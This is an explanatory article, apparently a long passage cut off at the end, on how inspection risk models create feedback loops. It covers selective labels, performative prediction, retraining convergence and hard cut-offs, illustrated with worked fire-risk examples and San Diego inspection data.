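# Feedback loops when risk models decide where inspectors look

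## How risk scores choose inspections and how inspections become training data

Fire, health and housing departments inspect buildings and businesses for hazards such as blocked exits, spoiled food and flaking lead paint. Some use a statistical model to help decide where to inspect. Analysts fit the model to past records, and it gives every building a *risk score*, an estimate of how likely that building is to have a fire, a violation or another bad outcome. The recorded outcome that the model predicts is its *label*. From time to time, analysts *retrain* the model by fitting it to newer records.

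By the time a risk model is retrained, inspectors have spent months going where the old version sent them, and their records are part of the new training data. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the system's output returns to it as input. The loop can entrench the model's errors or, under some conditions, correct them.

### More buildings than visits

Risk scores are mainly useful when a department cannot inspect everything. California requires fire departments to inspect every school, hotel, motel and residential building of three or more units once a year. San Diego's department completed about 61% of those inspections in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026 and left about 3,600 undone, according to Firehouse's *San Diego Needs 42 Firefighters to Address Inspection Backlog* (2026). It had completed 50% the year before. In *Playing with Fire*, the San Diego County Civil Grand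 Jury, a citizens' panel that examines local government, also counted 714 properties for which the department had no inspection record.

Some departments report higher inspection rates. Los Angeles reported inspecting all its residential buildings every year from 2019 to 2023, more than 56,000 of them in 2023, with the help of volunteers on overtime. The trade news site FireRescue1 found that almost all the other departments around San Diego reported full compliance in 2025, though most had fewer than 1,000 properties to cover.

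The gap is wider for inspections of brush, the dry vegetation that carries wildfire to houses. San Diego has 45,101 private parcels to check. The San Diego Office of the City Auditor (2026) calculated that, at the pace of August 2020 to September 2025, inspectors would reach each parcel every eight to ten years, while the goal was every one to three years. The inspectors chose their own cases with little oversight, visiting some parcels several times and others not at all, so inspection records are uneven even without a risk model.

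### One building through the cycle

Suppose a city has 10,000 apartment buildings, one of them a 1920s block of forty flats, and enough inspectors for 2,000 visits a year. In January the analysts fit a model to several years of records. Its inputs are age, size, complaints and past citations, which the city knows without going inside a building. The block scores 0.32. The analysts sort all 10,000 buildings by score and set the cutoff at the 2,000th, which scores 0.25.

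The block's score is above the cutoff for inspection, so an inspector visits in March, finds a propped-open fire door and dead smoke alarms, and cites the owner for both. The owner makes the repairs, and the inspector returns in April to check them. The database now holds a row with the block's characteristics and the label "violation". A nearly identical block across the street scored 0.24, so nobody visits it and its row has no label. The next January, the analysts retrain the model on this database.

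Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, set out the same cycle in general form. In each round:

1. The decision-maker puts a model into use.
2. The population responds, which produces characteristics X and outcomes Y.
3. The decision-maker observes X for everyone.
4. It computes a score f(X) and sets O = 1 if the score reaches a threshold τ, and O = 0 otherwise.
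5. It observes Y only where O = 1.

Valdrighi and colleagues' main example is a lender, who finds out whether an applicant repays only after granting the loan. An inspection department is in much the same position, because it finds out what is wrong at a site only after visiting. The researchers prove that a single round of retraining on only the selected cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even if using the model has changed nothing in the world.

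### Three kinds of label

How badly the cycle distorts the data depends first on what the department has chosen to predict.

Some events are recorded whether or not anyone inspects. Most fires are, because someone calls and the crew that responds files a report regardless of the building's risk score. The exceptions are small fires that residents put out themselves. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that when labels arrive independently of the decision, the decision does not filter the training data. An inspection can still change the outcome by preventing the fire.

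A violation enters the records only if an inspector visits and writes it down. Statisticians call such data *selective labels*, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for the cases somebody chose to examine. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as its example. A court can observe whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant.

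Selective labels make it hard to interpret the most common measure of success, the *hit rate*, which is the share of inspections that find a violation. Suppose that 1,500 of the 10,000 buildings in the imagined city have a violation, and that the 2,000 inspections find 700 of them. The hit rate is 35%, while the citywide rate is 15%. The department can calculate only the hit rate, because the other 800 violations are in the 8,000 buildings it didn't inspect.

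Violation labels also depend on how thoroughly inspectors look. In early 2025, San Diego's brush inspectors switched from walking the property to a quicker visual check from public spaces. The San Diego Office of the City Auditor found that the new method was about 30 times less likely, per inspection, to identify a violation. Citations can therefore fall sharply even when the brush has not changed.

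Complaints depend on who is willing and able to report. A tenant who fears eviction, or who does not know which office to call, may stay silent about a hazard that a neighbour would report. A complaint also does not guarantee an inspection. Oakland had received dozens of complaints about the Ghost Ship, a warehouse that people had unlawfully converted into homes and studios, before a fire there killed 36 people in December 2016. The fire department had not inspected it since at least 2004, according to the San Diego County Civil Grand Jury. A model trained to predict complaints would have had ample data about the building, but a model trained to predict violations would have had none from fire inspections for at least twelve years.

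### Five ways that using a model changes later data

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by which part of the system a decision affects: the pool of cases, a case's real condition, its measured characteristics, its outcome, or the data for the next model. For inspections, it is more useful to divide the effects into five channels, which overlap with these types but don't match them one for one.

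**Only visited places yield labels.** This tends to inflate the scores of the kinds of building that inspectors already visit and deflate the rest. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) describes the same problem in policing, where officers discover incidents only in the neighbourhoods the model sends them to, and those discoveries feed the next forecast. In a building department, the effect depends largely on how analysts treat the rows without labels. If they count unvisited buildings as free of violations, they enter 800 false negatives in the imagined city, and the unvisited kinds of building look safer every year. If they drop those rows, the model has to extrapolate from buildings above the line to buildings below it, and the error can go in either direction.

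**The visit fixes hazards.** This makes later risk estimates too low. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a score which shows that a certain drug raises the risk of emergency hospital admission. Doctors see the score and take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. A new score fitted to the patients' original characteristics and their later outcomes will then underestimate the danger of the drug. The old score estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome given the characteristics. The new one estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)], the expected outcome once the old score ρ₀ has been computed and people have acted on it. For a building, the new score no longer estimates *untreated risk*, the risk the building would have if nobody inspected it.

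How soon a repair affects the training data depends on the label. A citation records what the inspector found before any repair, so the March visit to the 1920s block produces an accurate label. The repair affects the data only at the next visit, when the alarms work. If the label is fires, the repair affects the data immediately, because a fire that the March visit prevented is recorded as "no fire" in that same year's data.

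The size of the effect depends on whether anyone makes the owner do the repairs. Between August 2020 and April 2025, 910 of San Diego's proactive brush inspections found violations, and 747 (82%) had a documented reinspection. The share was 46% for complaint-based inspections. The department charged no penalties or reinspection fees over roughly the same period. An inspection that leads to no repair still adds a label, but the hazard remains in place and visible.

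Owners who expect an inspection may clean up beforehand, which lowers their scores, while owners who have worked out that nobody is coming may let conditions worsen. Pagan and colleagues discuss a model in which the rate of incidents at a site falls in proportion to inspection and rises where there is none. This is an assumption rather than a measurement, but it is reasonable where penalties are large enough to matter to owners. If the model is trained on violations, the decline of uninspected buildings goes unrecorded, whereas fire records eventually show some of it.

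Owners can also change what the model measures without changing the hazard. For example, a restaurant could lower its score by reopening under a new licence that doesn't carry over its record of citations.

**Inspectors judge differently when they know or guess the score.** An inspector who arrives at a "high-risk" address may open more cupboards and give less benefit of the doubt. This inflates high scores, and it deflates low ones if inspectors hurry through buildings they think are safe. The most readily available evidence concerns a related but separate problem, differences between inspectors. *Beyond Ads* (2021), a review of decision algorithms in law and public policy, notes these differences in workplace, mining, nursing-home and nuclear safety inspections, and warns that an algorithm may send more visits to wherever inspectors are strictest. Chicago's restaurant model used the group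 of inspectors as one of its inputs, according to *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021). That lets analysts distinguish the effect of strict inspectors from that of dirty kitchens, but it doesn't correct for an inspector who becomes stricter on seeing the score.

Many models use past violations to predict new ones. The model in *Temporal Screening of High-Risk Food Service Inspections in New York State, 2023–2025*, for example, ranks upcoming inspections partly from earlier inspection results and inspectors' comments. Past citations inflate the scores of places that have already been inspected. The 1920s block now has two citations on file, while its twin across the street has none because nobody has inspected it. Time since the last visit usually has the opposite effect. If the model treats a long gap as a sign of risk, a visit lowers the block's score, while the twin's score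 rises each year until it is high enough to trigger an inspection. Inspection history can therefore create what systems theorists call a *reinforcing* loop, which amplifies its input, or a *balancing* loop, which dampens it, depending on which variables the analysts include. A feedback loop can also improve the data. In a simulated recommender system, Pagan and colleagues started one group of users with systematically low measurements, and the loop removed the error as accurate observations accumulated.

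The channels do not reach every kind of label equally:

| Channel | Effect on later scores | Labels it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Only visited places yield labels | Mostly up for the kinds of building visited, down for the rest | Violations |
| The visit fixes hazards | Down for visited buildings | Fires at once; violations from the next visit; complaints |
| Owners change their behaviour | Down where owners expect a visit; up where they do not, if anyone records the result | All three |
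| Inspectors judge differently | Up for high scores, down for low ones | Violations |
| Inspection history becomes an input | Up through past citations, down after a recent visit | Any, because it acts through the inputs |

Several feedback channels can affect the same building at once. After the March visit, the 1920s block's citations raise its next risk score, even though its better fire door has lowered its true risk. If the hit rate falls the following year, that alone doesn't show whether the repairs worked, the model deteriorated, or inspectors started to look less closely.

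### Whom to inspect, and whom to inspect first

A risk score can decide which establishments get inspected, or only when. Chicago's model only changed the timing, moving riskier restaurants earlier in a cycle of routine inspections. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) explains that the model was not meant to change how often any restaurant was inspected. If every establishment is eventually inspected, each one gets a label, so missing labels cannot cause a feedback loop.

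The other four stay open. Earlier visits get hazards fixed sooner, and inspectors can still react to a high score. Ordering also changes the date of each observation, so if the riskiest kitchens are all inspected in the same season, analysts may confuse the effect of the season with the effect of the kitchen.

When a department can't finish its inspection list within the year, the order of the list determines which buildings get inspected. A department that sorts its mandatory inspections by risk score and completes 61% of them leaves out the lowest-scoring 39%. If it starts again from the top each January, some buildings may never provide a training label. A department that finishes its list every year, as Los Angeles reports doing for residential buildings, could use the same scores with much less damage to its data.

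### Changes that the model did not cause

Risk models also go out of date for reasons unrelated to their use. *Distribution shift* is the general term for a change between a model's training data and the data it is now applied to. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates endogenous shift, which follows from decisions the model prompted, from exogenous shift, which has outside causes. All five channels are endogenous. Theorists call such effects *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that prompts actions that change the outcomes or data it is meant to predict.

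Outside change takes two forms, which Fybish and Susnjak also distinguish. In a covariate shift, the mix of buildings changes, but a building of a given kind is as risky as before. New construction can cause this kind of shift. San Diego, for example, approved 6,166 multiple-home building permits in 2024. In a concept shift, the chance of the outcome changes for the same kind of building, as when a city adopts a stricter code and a staircase that used to be legal becomes a violation.

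Poor record-keeping can also change the number of buildings listed for inspection. San Diego's count of hotels, motels and apartment buildings due for inspection rose from 7,622 in fiscal 2023 to 9,506 in 2024, then fell to 8,241 in 2025. Construction cannot explain the fall, and the San Diego County Civil Grand Jury reports that the department responsible for the inspections has struggled to keep an accurate list.

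A model can also become inaccurate when conditions change after its training data was collected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses "zombie predictions", Koepke and Robinson's 2018 term for forecasts that overestimate risk because they ignore recent reforms, such as bail reforms that reduce rearrests. A fire model trained before a city required landlords to install sprinklers would overestimate risk for the same reason.

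The usual response to an outside change, such as the sprinkler law, is to retrain the model on the newest records, because the latest year is then the best guide to the next. But after a year of successful targeted visits, the newest records describe buildings that inspectors have just made safer. If the department stops visiting these buildings because their scores are low, their risk will rise back toward what it was without visits.

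## What the theory of performative prediction says about retraining

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard answer to whether retraining on each new year's records eventually stops this rise and fall in risk and, if it does, what sort of model the department is left with. The framework assumes that every case yields a label, so it is better suited to a model that predicts fires than to one that predicts violations.

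### The distribution map

Analysts normally fit a model as if the source of the data won't change. They choose the model's parameters θ, a list of numbers, to give the lowest average *loss* on past cases. The loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the forecast gets further from the outcome.

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source of data with a *distribution map*, D(θ). For each possible model θ, it gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model. In a fire department, D(θ) would describe the buildings and fires the city would record in a year of following that model's scores. A different model would send inspectors to different buildings, and different fires would occur. Nobody knows the whole map, because a department sees data only from models it has used.

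The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

"Risk" here is the statistical term for average loss, not the risk of fire. The expression's parameters appear in both the forecast and the data, so changing the model also changes what it has to predict.

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A stable model need not be optimal, because another model that does worse on those data might have done better on the data that its own use would have produced.

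Stability is easier to check than optimality. The department uses a model for a year, refits it, and sees whether it gets the same model. Checking optimality would require data collected under all the models it never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them.

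### A 6% fire risk

Take a large group of identical buildings, each with a 6% chance of a fire in a given year if nobody inspects it. An inspection halves that chance to 3%. The department draws lots, and a building's chance of inspection is ten times its risk score, up to a maximum of 100%. If the score is θ, the share of buildings that have a fire is

0.06 − 0.03 × 10θ = 0.06 − 0.3θ

Analysts fit the first model to records from before the inspections began, so its score is 6%. Inspectors visit 60% of the buildings, and 4.2% of all the buildings have a fire. The retrained model gives a score of 4.2%, inspectors visit 42% of the buildings, and the fire rate rises to 4.74%. The next scores are 4.58% and 4.63%, and the scores settle at 0.06 ÷ 1.3, or about 4.6%.

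The score is stable at 4.6%. It is also a correct forecast, because 4.6% of the buildings do have a fire, and a department that compares forecasts with outcomes will find nothing wrong. But the untreated risk is still 6%, and anyone who reads the score as untreated risk will underestimate it by about a quarter.

The error leads to more fires. If the department had stayed with the first score and never retrained, it would have kept visiting 60% of the buildings, and 420 in every 10,000 would have had a fire each year. At the stable score it visits 46%, and 462 in every 10,000 have a fire each year.

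Retraining also distorts comparisons between buildings. Suppose a second group has the same 6% untreated risk, but from causes that inspections cannot affect, such as arson. Its score stays at 6%, so inspectors keep visiting 60% of these buildings, where visits prevent nothing, but only 46% of the first group, where visits reduce the risk.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges under three conditions, each with its own constant.

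- **Sensitivity (ε).** Similar models must produce similar data. If two models differ by some distance, the data they produce may differ by at most ε times that distance. The distance between data distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least effort it takes to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of soil. For a yes-or-no outcome such as fire in identical buildings, it is simply the difference between the two fire rates.
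- **Strong convexity (γ).** The loss must curve upward, like the inside of a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere. The steeper the bowl, the less the best-fitting model moves when something nudges the data.
- **Smoothness (β).** A small change in the data or the model must not change the slope of the loss too abruptly. The slope may change by at most β for each unit of change.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. If the model moves by a distance r, the data it produces move by at most εr. The slope of the loss then changes by at most βεr, and the model that minimizes the loss moves by at most βεr/γ. So each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less. That factor is below 1 when ε is less than γ/β, so the distance shrinks towards zero.

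In the fire example, take the loss to be half of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a fire and 0 for none. Then β and γ both equal 1, so the condition is that a one-point rise in the score must change the fire rate by less than one point. Here a one-point rise changes the rate by 0.3 points, so ε is 0.3 and the model converges quickly. The first score is 1.4 percentage points from the stable one, the second 0.4 and the third 0.1. With 10,000 buildings, chance moves the yearly fire rate by about 0.2 points, so after the second retraining the department could not tell the remaining adjustment from noise.

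Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. One counterexample uses a loss shaped like a straight line instead of a bowl. Such a loss is always lowest at one end of the allowed range, so even a tiny response in the data can make retraining switch the model between the two ends forever.

A response that is too strong has the same effect. Suppose the department inspects nothing that scores below 3.5%, everything that scores above 4.5%, and a rising share in between. In that band, a one-point rise in the score cuts the fire rate by three points, so ε is 3. A stable score exists, at 4.125%, but retraining never reaches it. At a score of 6%, the department inspects every building and the fire rate falls to 3%. The retrained model then gives a score of 3%, so the department inspects nothing and the rate returns to 6%.

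### Hard cut-offs

Most departments don't hold lotteries, so suppose this one instead inspects every building that scores above 4%. The score again alternates between 6% and 3% forever, but this time no stable score exists, because any score above 4% produces a fire rate of 3% and any score of 4% or less produces 6%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which an outcome flips when the forecast crosses one half.

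The cut-off breaks the sensitivity condition. Models that give scores of 4.00% and 4.01% are almost identical, but the fire rates that result differ by three points. Bringing the scores closer together on either side of the cut-off doesn't reduce the difference, so no finite ε is large enough. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to economists of the 1950s, who asked whether a public forecast could come true after people had reacted to it. On a graph of outcomes against forecasts, the accurate forecasts lie along the diagonal. A continuous curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal somewhere, but a curve with a jump can cross from one side to the other without touching it.

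Real decisions do produce such jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites Wisconsin's public schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. The actual graduation rate jumps at that threshold.

Still, the fire example exaggerates the problem, because all its buildings share one score and cross the cut-off together. Suppose instead that the scores are spread evenly over a three-point band around the cut-off, and that retraining can only shift them all by the same amount. A one-point shift then moves a third of the buildings across the cut-off. Each of their fire rates changes by three points, so the overall rate changes by one point, which is exactly the theorem's limit. Retraining should therefore settle down in a city with varied buildings and widely spread scores, but may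 not where thousands of similar blocks score within a point or two of each other.

A department with a fixed number of visits usually works down a ranked list, and rankings can alternate too. Suppose there are two groups of 2,000 identical buildings and enough inspectors for 2,000 visits a year. Whichever group they visit this year has fewer fires, so the retrained model ranks the other group first next year. The scores never settle, which is bad for the forecasts but not necessarily for the tenants, because every building still gets a visit every second year, which is a sensible schedule.

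Theorists have found two ways to restore stability despite a cut-off. The simpler one is to refit the model on all past records instead of only the latest year's. In the 4% example, the scores then run 6%, 4.5%, 4%, 4.5%, 4.2%, 4% and so on, settling towards 4%, and in the long run inspectors visit two years in three. But 4% is the department's own cut-off, and the score would converge on it even if the buildings' untreated risk were 5% or 7%, so it no longer shows how risky they are without inspections.

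The more general remedy is to keep several successive models and pick one at random each time. Farina and Perdomo prove that such a mixture can always be stable, on average, however the world responds to the models. A single stable model, by contrast, may not exist. Even where one does, finding it can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. Like the stable score, though, the mixture fits the fires that happen under inspection, so the untreated risk remains unknown.

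Every new model also takes time to try out. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo count the models an organisation must deploy before it reaches a stable mixture. Their method needs a number roughly proportional to d × log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the error the organisation will accept. They also prove that, when δ is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. That number is manageable for an online platform that updates its model every week, but a fire department that retrains once a year, with twenty inputs, could need decades. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) offers a partial shortcut by showing that training on a combination of earlier distributions can converge faster than training on the latest one alone.

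### Learning and steering

The stable score in the graded example, 4.6%, does not have the lowest performative risk. The table compares three scores that the department could use year after year.

| Score in use | Buildings inspected | Buildings with a fire | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (stable) | 46% | 4.6% | 0.022 |
| 6% (never retrained) | 60% | 4.2% | 0.020 |
| 10% (optimal) | 100% | 3% | 0.017 |

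The loss keeps falling until the score reaches 10%, where inspectors already visit every building. A higher score prevents no more fires and only makes the forecast worse, so 10% is optimal. It is a poor forecast, more than three times the actual fire rate of 3%, but it has the lowest loss because most of the loss does not depend on the forecast's accuracy. Nobody can predict which buildings in an identical group will burn, and the unavoidable loss from this uncertainty shrinks as fires become rarer. At the stable score, the unavoidable part is the whole loss of 0.022. At a score of 10%, it is about 0.0145, and the forecast's error adds only 0.0025.

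Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between *learning* and *steering*. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, they split the replacement's performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = [loss of θ on the current data] + [change in the loss of θ when the data shift from D(φ) to D(θ)]

Learning reduces the first part by fitting the current data, and steering reduces the second by moving the world to a state that is easier to predict. Changing the score from its stable value to 10% raises the first part from 0.022 to 0.0235 because the new score fits the current data worse. Steering then subtracts 0.0065, bringing the total to 0.017.

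Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is γ-strongly convex and changing the data by one unit changes the loss by at most L, any stable model is within 2Lε/γ of any optimal one. In the fire example, L is one half, ε is 0.3 and γ is 1, so the two scores can differ by at most 30 percentage points. The real gap is 5.4 points, so the bound holds, but it is of little use when all the scores lie between 3% and 10%.

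In this example, steering prevents fires by luck, because the loss measures only how predictable the outcomes are. Suppose that 80% of a group of old buildings would have a violation if nobody came, and that a visit cuts this to 40%. A perfect forecast has an average loss of 0.08 if the inspectors stay away and 0.12 if they visit, because an outcome with a 40% chance is harder to predict than one with an 80% chance. An agency that judged itself by prediction error would score best by leaving the most dangerous buildings uninspected. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on learning systems, makes the general point that success in this framework amounts to making the population highly predictable.

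Prediction error also leaves out the cost of visits. Under the optimal score, inspectors visit every building, which few departments can afford. A safety agency wants to know how much harm each visit prevents. It can learn this only by comparing similar buildings with and without a visit, as the field trials described later try to do.

### Effects that build up over several rounds

In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, the data depend only on the current model. But a building's risk also depends on its history. A new fire door lasts for decades, and an owner who stops maintaining a sprinkler system may face no consequences for years. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a *transition map*, in which this year's data depend on both the current model and last year's data.

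If half of each year's fire rate in the graded fire example carries over from the year before, and half responds to the current inspections, the scores run 6%, 5.1%, 4.8%, 4.7%, and approach the same 4.6% without overshooting. The slower response makes the effect of inspection easy to underestimate. The fire rate falls by 0.9 points after the first year, although the same level of inspection would eventually cut it by 1.8 points. Under the hard 4% cut-off, the carry-over narrows the swings to between about 4% and 5% but doesn't end them.

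Memory can also keep retraining from converging when it otherwise would. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is less than 1, a stricter condition than the original one. With a squared loss, it lowers the limit on ε from 1 to one half. They give an example in which last year's outcome and the current forecast both push the next outcome upward. With ε at 0.6, retraining converges without memory, but with memory each step is 1.2 times as large as the one before, so the model diverges. In the fire example the two forces oppose each other, so memory stabilizes retraining. The reinforcing loop that past citations can create may be closer to the diverging case.

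One response is to retrain less often. Brown and colleagues analyse delayed retraining, in which the institution keeps a model until the data have stopped moving before refitting it. They simulated loan applicants in three groups that learn of a new model at different speeds. Delayed retraining needed fewer refits in most of their settings, but it took more calendar time than retraining every round. It also did little for fairness between the groups. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group got 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest under ordinary retraining and 2.1% more under delayed retraining. Landlords may differ in the same way, if a firm with a hundred buildings works out what triggers an inspection sooner than an owner with one.

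Waiting is also a serious drawback when a department has only one year of new fires to learn from each year. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that a population may take years to settle after a new model arrives. They know of no solution for an institution that has to learn from the real world at that pace.

### Changing buildings and learning from them

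All these results concern whether retraining settles. They don't address how well a model fitted to buildings that a department has already changed will work for other buildings, as when a city tries a model in one district and then extends it to the rest. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how wrong such a model can be. The limits depend heavily on the share of cases in the sample that changed in response to the predictions. The more a department improves its buildings, the weaker the guarantee for a model trained on them, which the researchers call a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

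They illustrate it with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3%) had at least one recorded characteristic change within two weeks. From this the researchers calculated, with 95% confidence, that the model's logistic loss in the wider population would exceed its loss on the training data by no more than 0.3. Of that, 0.29 came from the 3% of people whose data had changed, and 0.01 from the limited size of the sample. In the imagined city of 10,000 apartment buildings, where inspectors find 700 violations a year, full compliance would change 7% of the buildings.

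These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors may be far smaller. The worst case is strange: the sample behaves just as the model predicted, and everyone else does the opposite. The researchers also had no record of the predictions German job centres actually used, so they present the calculation as an illustration.

Their practical advice is to keep using the first model on new cases, and to use the later, altered data to estimate how strongly people respond to predictions. This advice only partly suits a fire department. The first model is the closest to untreated risk, as the 6% example shows. But the proof assumes that only predictions change the data, and outside changes such as the sprinkler law also make the first model out of date. The department has to separate the two kinds of change before it can decide which records to trust.

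### Where inspection departments depart from the theory

Hard cut-offs and lasting repairs already violate two of the original theorem's assumptions, and limited staffing violates another that is common in later work. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a simpler setting, *outcome performativity*, in which a prediction changes only the outcome of the case it concerns. Their example is a school that gives extra help to students with low predicted chances of graduating, which closely resembles an inspection programme. The setting requires that helping one student takes nothing away from another. In a department that can make only 2,000 visits, each building added to the inspection list displaces another, so a building's fire risk depends on other buildings' scores as well as its own.

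The department does control the loss. Ordinary logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, does not meet the strong convexity condition, but analysts can fix this by adding a penalty for large parameters. The theorem does not cover decision trees or the many methods built on them. Decision trees sort buildings by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a small change in the data can change the questions.

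A further difficulty is that the basic theorem assumes analysts see the whole distribution that a model produces. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require that the distribution respond to the model no more than half as strongly as the basic theorem allows. They also require a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of variables. A city with a few hundred fires a year and dozens of inputs has far too few cases, so its scores will keep moving with chance even when they should stay still in theory.

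A department also cannot easily find out whether the world's response to its own model is weak enough. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition map exists, let alone to measure its sensitivity. They suggest reading their theorems as conditional statements that simple retraining is reasonable if the world does not react too strongly. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no research that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments, since this would require deploying many different models and observing the effects of each. Most experiments in the field start with a real dataset and add an invented response. Methods for estimating the response from a department's own records do exist and are discussed later with the other corrections.

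The most important assumption for inspectors is still that every case yields a label, and this does not hold for violations. Even a weak, smooth response to the model does not protect against the error that Valdrighi and colleagues describe, because that error can arise with no response at all.

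## What happens when only inspected buildings produce labels

When only inspected buildings produce labels, an early mistake in a model that predicts violations can grow, stay the same or fade, depending on how analysts use the records.

### Accuracy on inspected buildings

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues set out to compare an algorithm's bail decisions with judges' decisions. Court records could not show which were better, because they contained no outcomes for defendants whom the judges had kept in jail but the algorithm would have released.

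An inspection department has the same difficulty when it checks its own model. In the imagined city, inspectors visited the 2,000 highest-scoring buildings and found 700 violations. Suppose the model had forecast exactly 700 violations there and 400 among the 8,000 buildings that nobody visited. The unvisited buildings actually have 800 violations, twice the forecast. The department can't detect this error from its records, because they cover only the visited buildings, where the forecast was correct.

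Comparing two models is harder still. Suppose a proposed replacement would choose 1,200 of the same buildings and 800 different ones. The department has no outcomes for those 800. If analysts count them as clean, the replacement can at best tie with the old model, however good it is. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem, which is that the data for judging a new decision system come from the system that people hope to improve. Medical researchers have long called a similar problem *verification bias*, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors give only some patients the definitive test for a disease, the results can mislead them about how accurate a cheaper test is.

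Lakkaraju and colleagues work around the problem with *contraction*, a method that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Analysts start with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known. The algorithm removes the riskiest defendants from this group until as many remain as a stricter judge released. The analysts then compare how many people in the remaining group and in the stricter judge's group failed to appear. The comparison is fair only if courts assign cases to judges at random.

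An inspection department could run the same test if it assigned buildings to inspectors at random. Suppose two inspectors each receive a list of 500 buildings, and one visits 300 while the other visits 200. Analysts would take the 200 buildings with the highest risk scores among the first inspector's 300 and compare the violations found there with the second inspector's total. The test would not work where inspectors choose their own cases, as San Diego's brush inspectors did. It also provides no information about the 200 buildings the first inspector skipped.

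Analysts can also try to correct for selection by giving extra weight to the kinds of building that inspectors rarely visit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only under two conditions. First, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, selection must be unrelated to the outcome. An inspector who skips a building because it looks tidy from the street breaks this condition if nobody records that impression. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of selection. A hard cut-off on the risk score breaks this condition, and no weight can make up for a kind of building with no labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) therefore argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers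 knew.

Where the conditions fail, analysts can still calculate a range. With no assumptions, 700 violations in 2,000 visits are compatible with any citywide rate from 7% to 87%, because the other 8,000 buildings could all be clean or all be in violation. If analysts assume that unvisited buildings are no worse on average than visited ones, the upper limit falls to 35%. Both ranges contain the true rate of 15%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops more refined ranges, but they too are reliable only if their assumptions hold.

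### An urn of past finds

The best-known account of how missing labels feed on themselves comes from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, by Ensign and colleagues. They model a police officer who chooses each day between two neighbourhoods. With an inspector and two districts, the model works like this:

1. An urn holds one ball for each violation on record, red for the north district and black for the south.
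2. Each morning the inspector draws a ball at random, puts it back, and goes to the district of that colour.
3. The inspector finds a violation with probability λ, the district's true violation rate.
4. After a find, the inspector adds a ball of the same colour. After a clean visit, the urn stays as it was.

Suppose that both districts have the same rate, but the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones because of early luck. The next ball to go in is red with probability 0.6, which makes the red share 7/11, and black with probability 0.4, which makes it 6/11. The average of the two is

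0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

The same calculation applies at every later step, so the expected share of visits to the north stays at 60%. More inspections don't reveal that the districts are equal. If the inspector instead chose a district by tossing a fair coin each morning, the finds in the two districts would even out.

In any single city, the north's share of visits drifts for a while and then settles. Ensign and colleagues show that its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. With six red and four black, the standard deviation is about 15 percentage points, and the north has a one-in-four chance of ending up with fewer than half the visits. With 600 and 400, the standard deviation is only 1.5 points. A longer record therefore makes the outcome more predictable, but preserves any bias in the record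 almost exactly.

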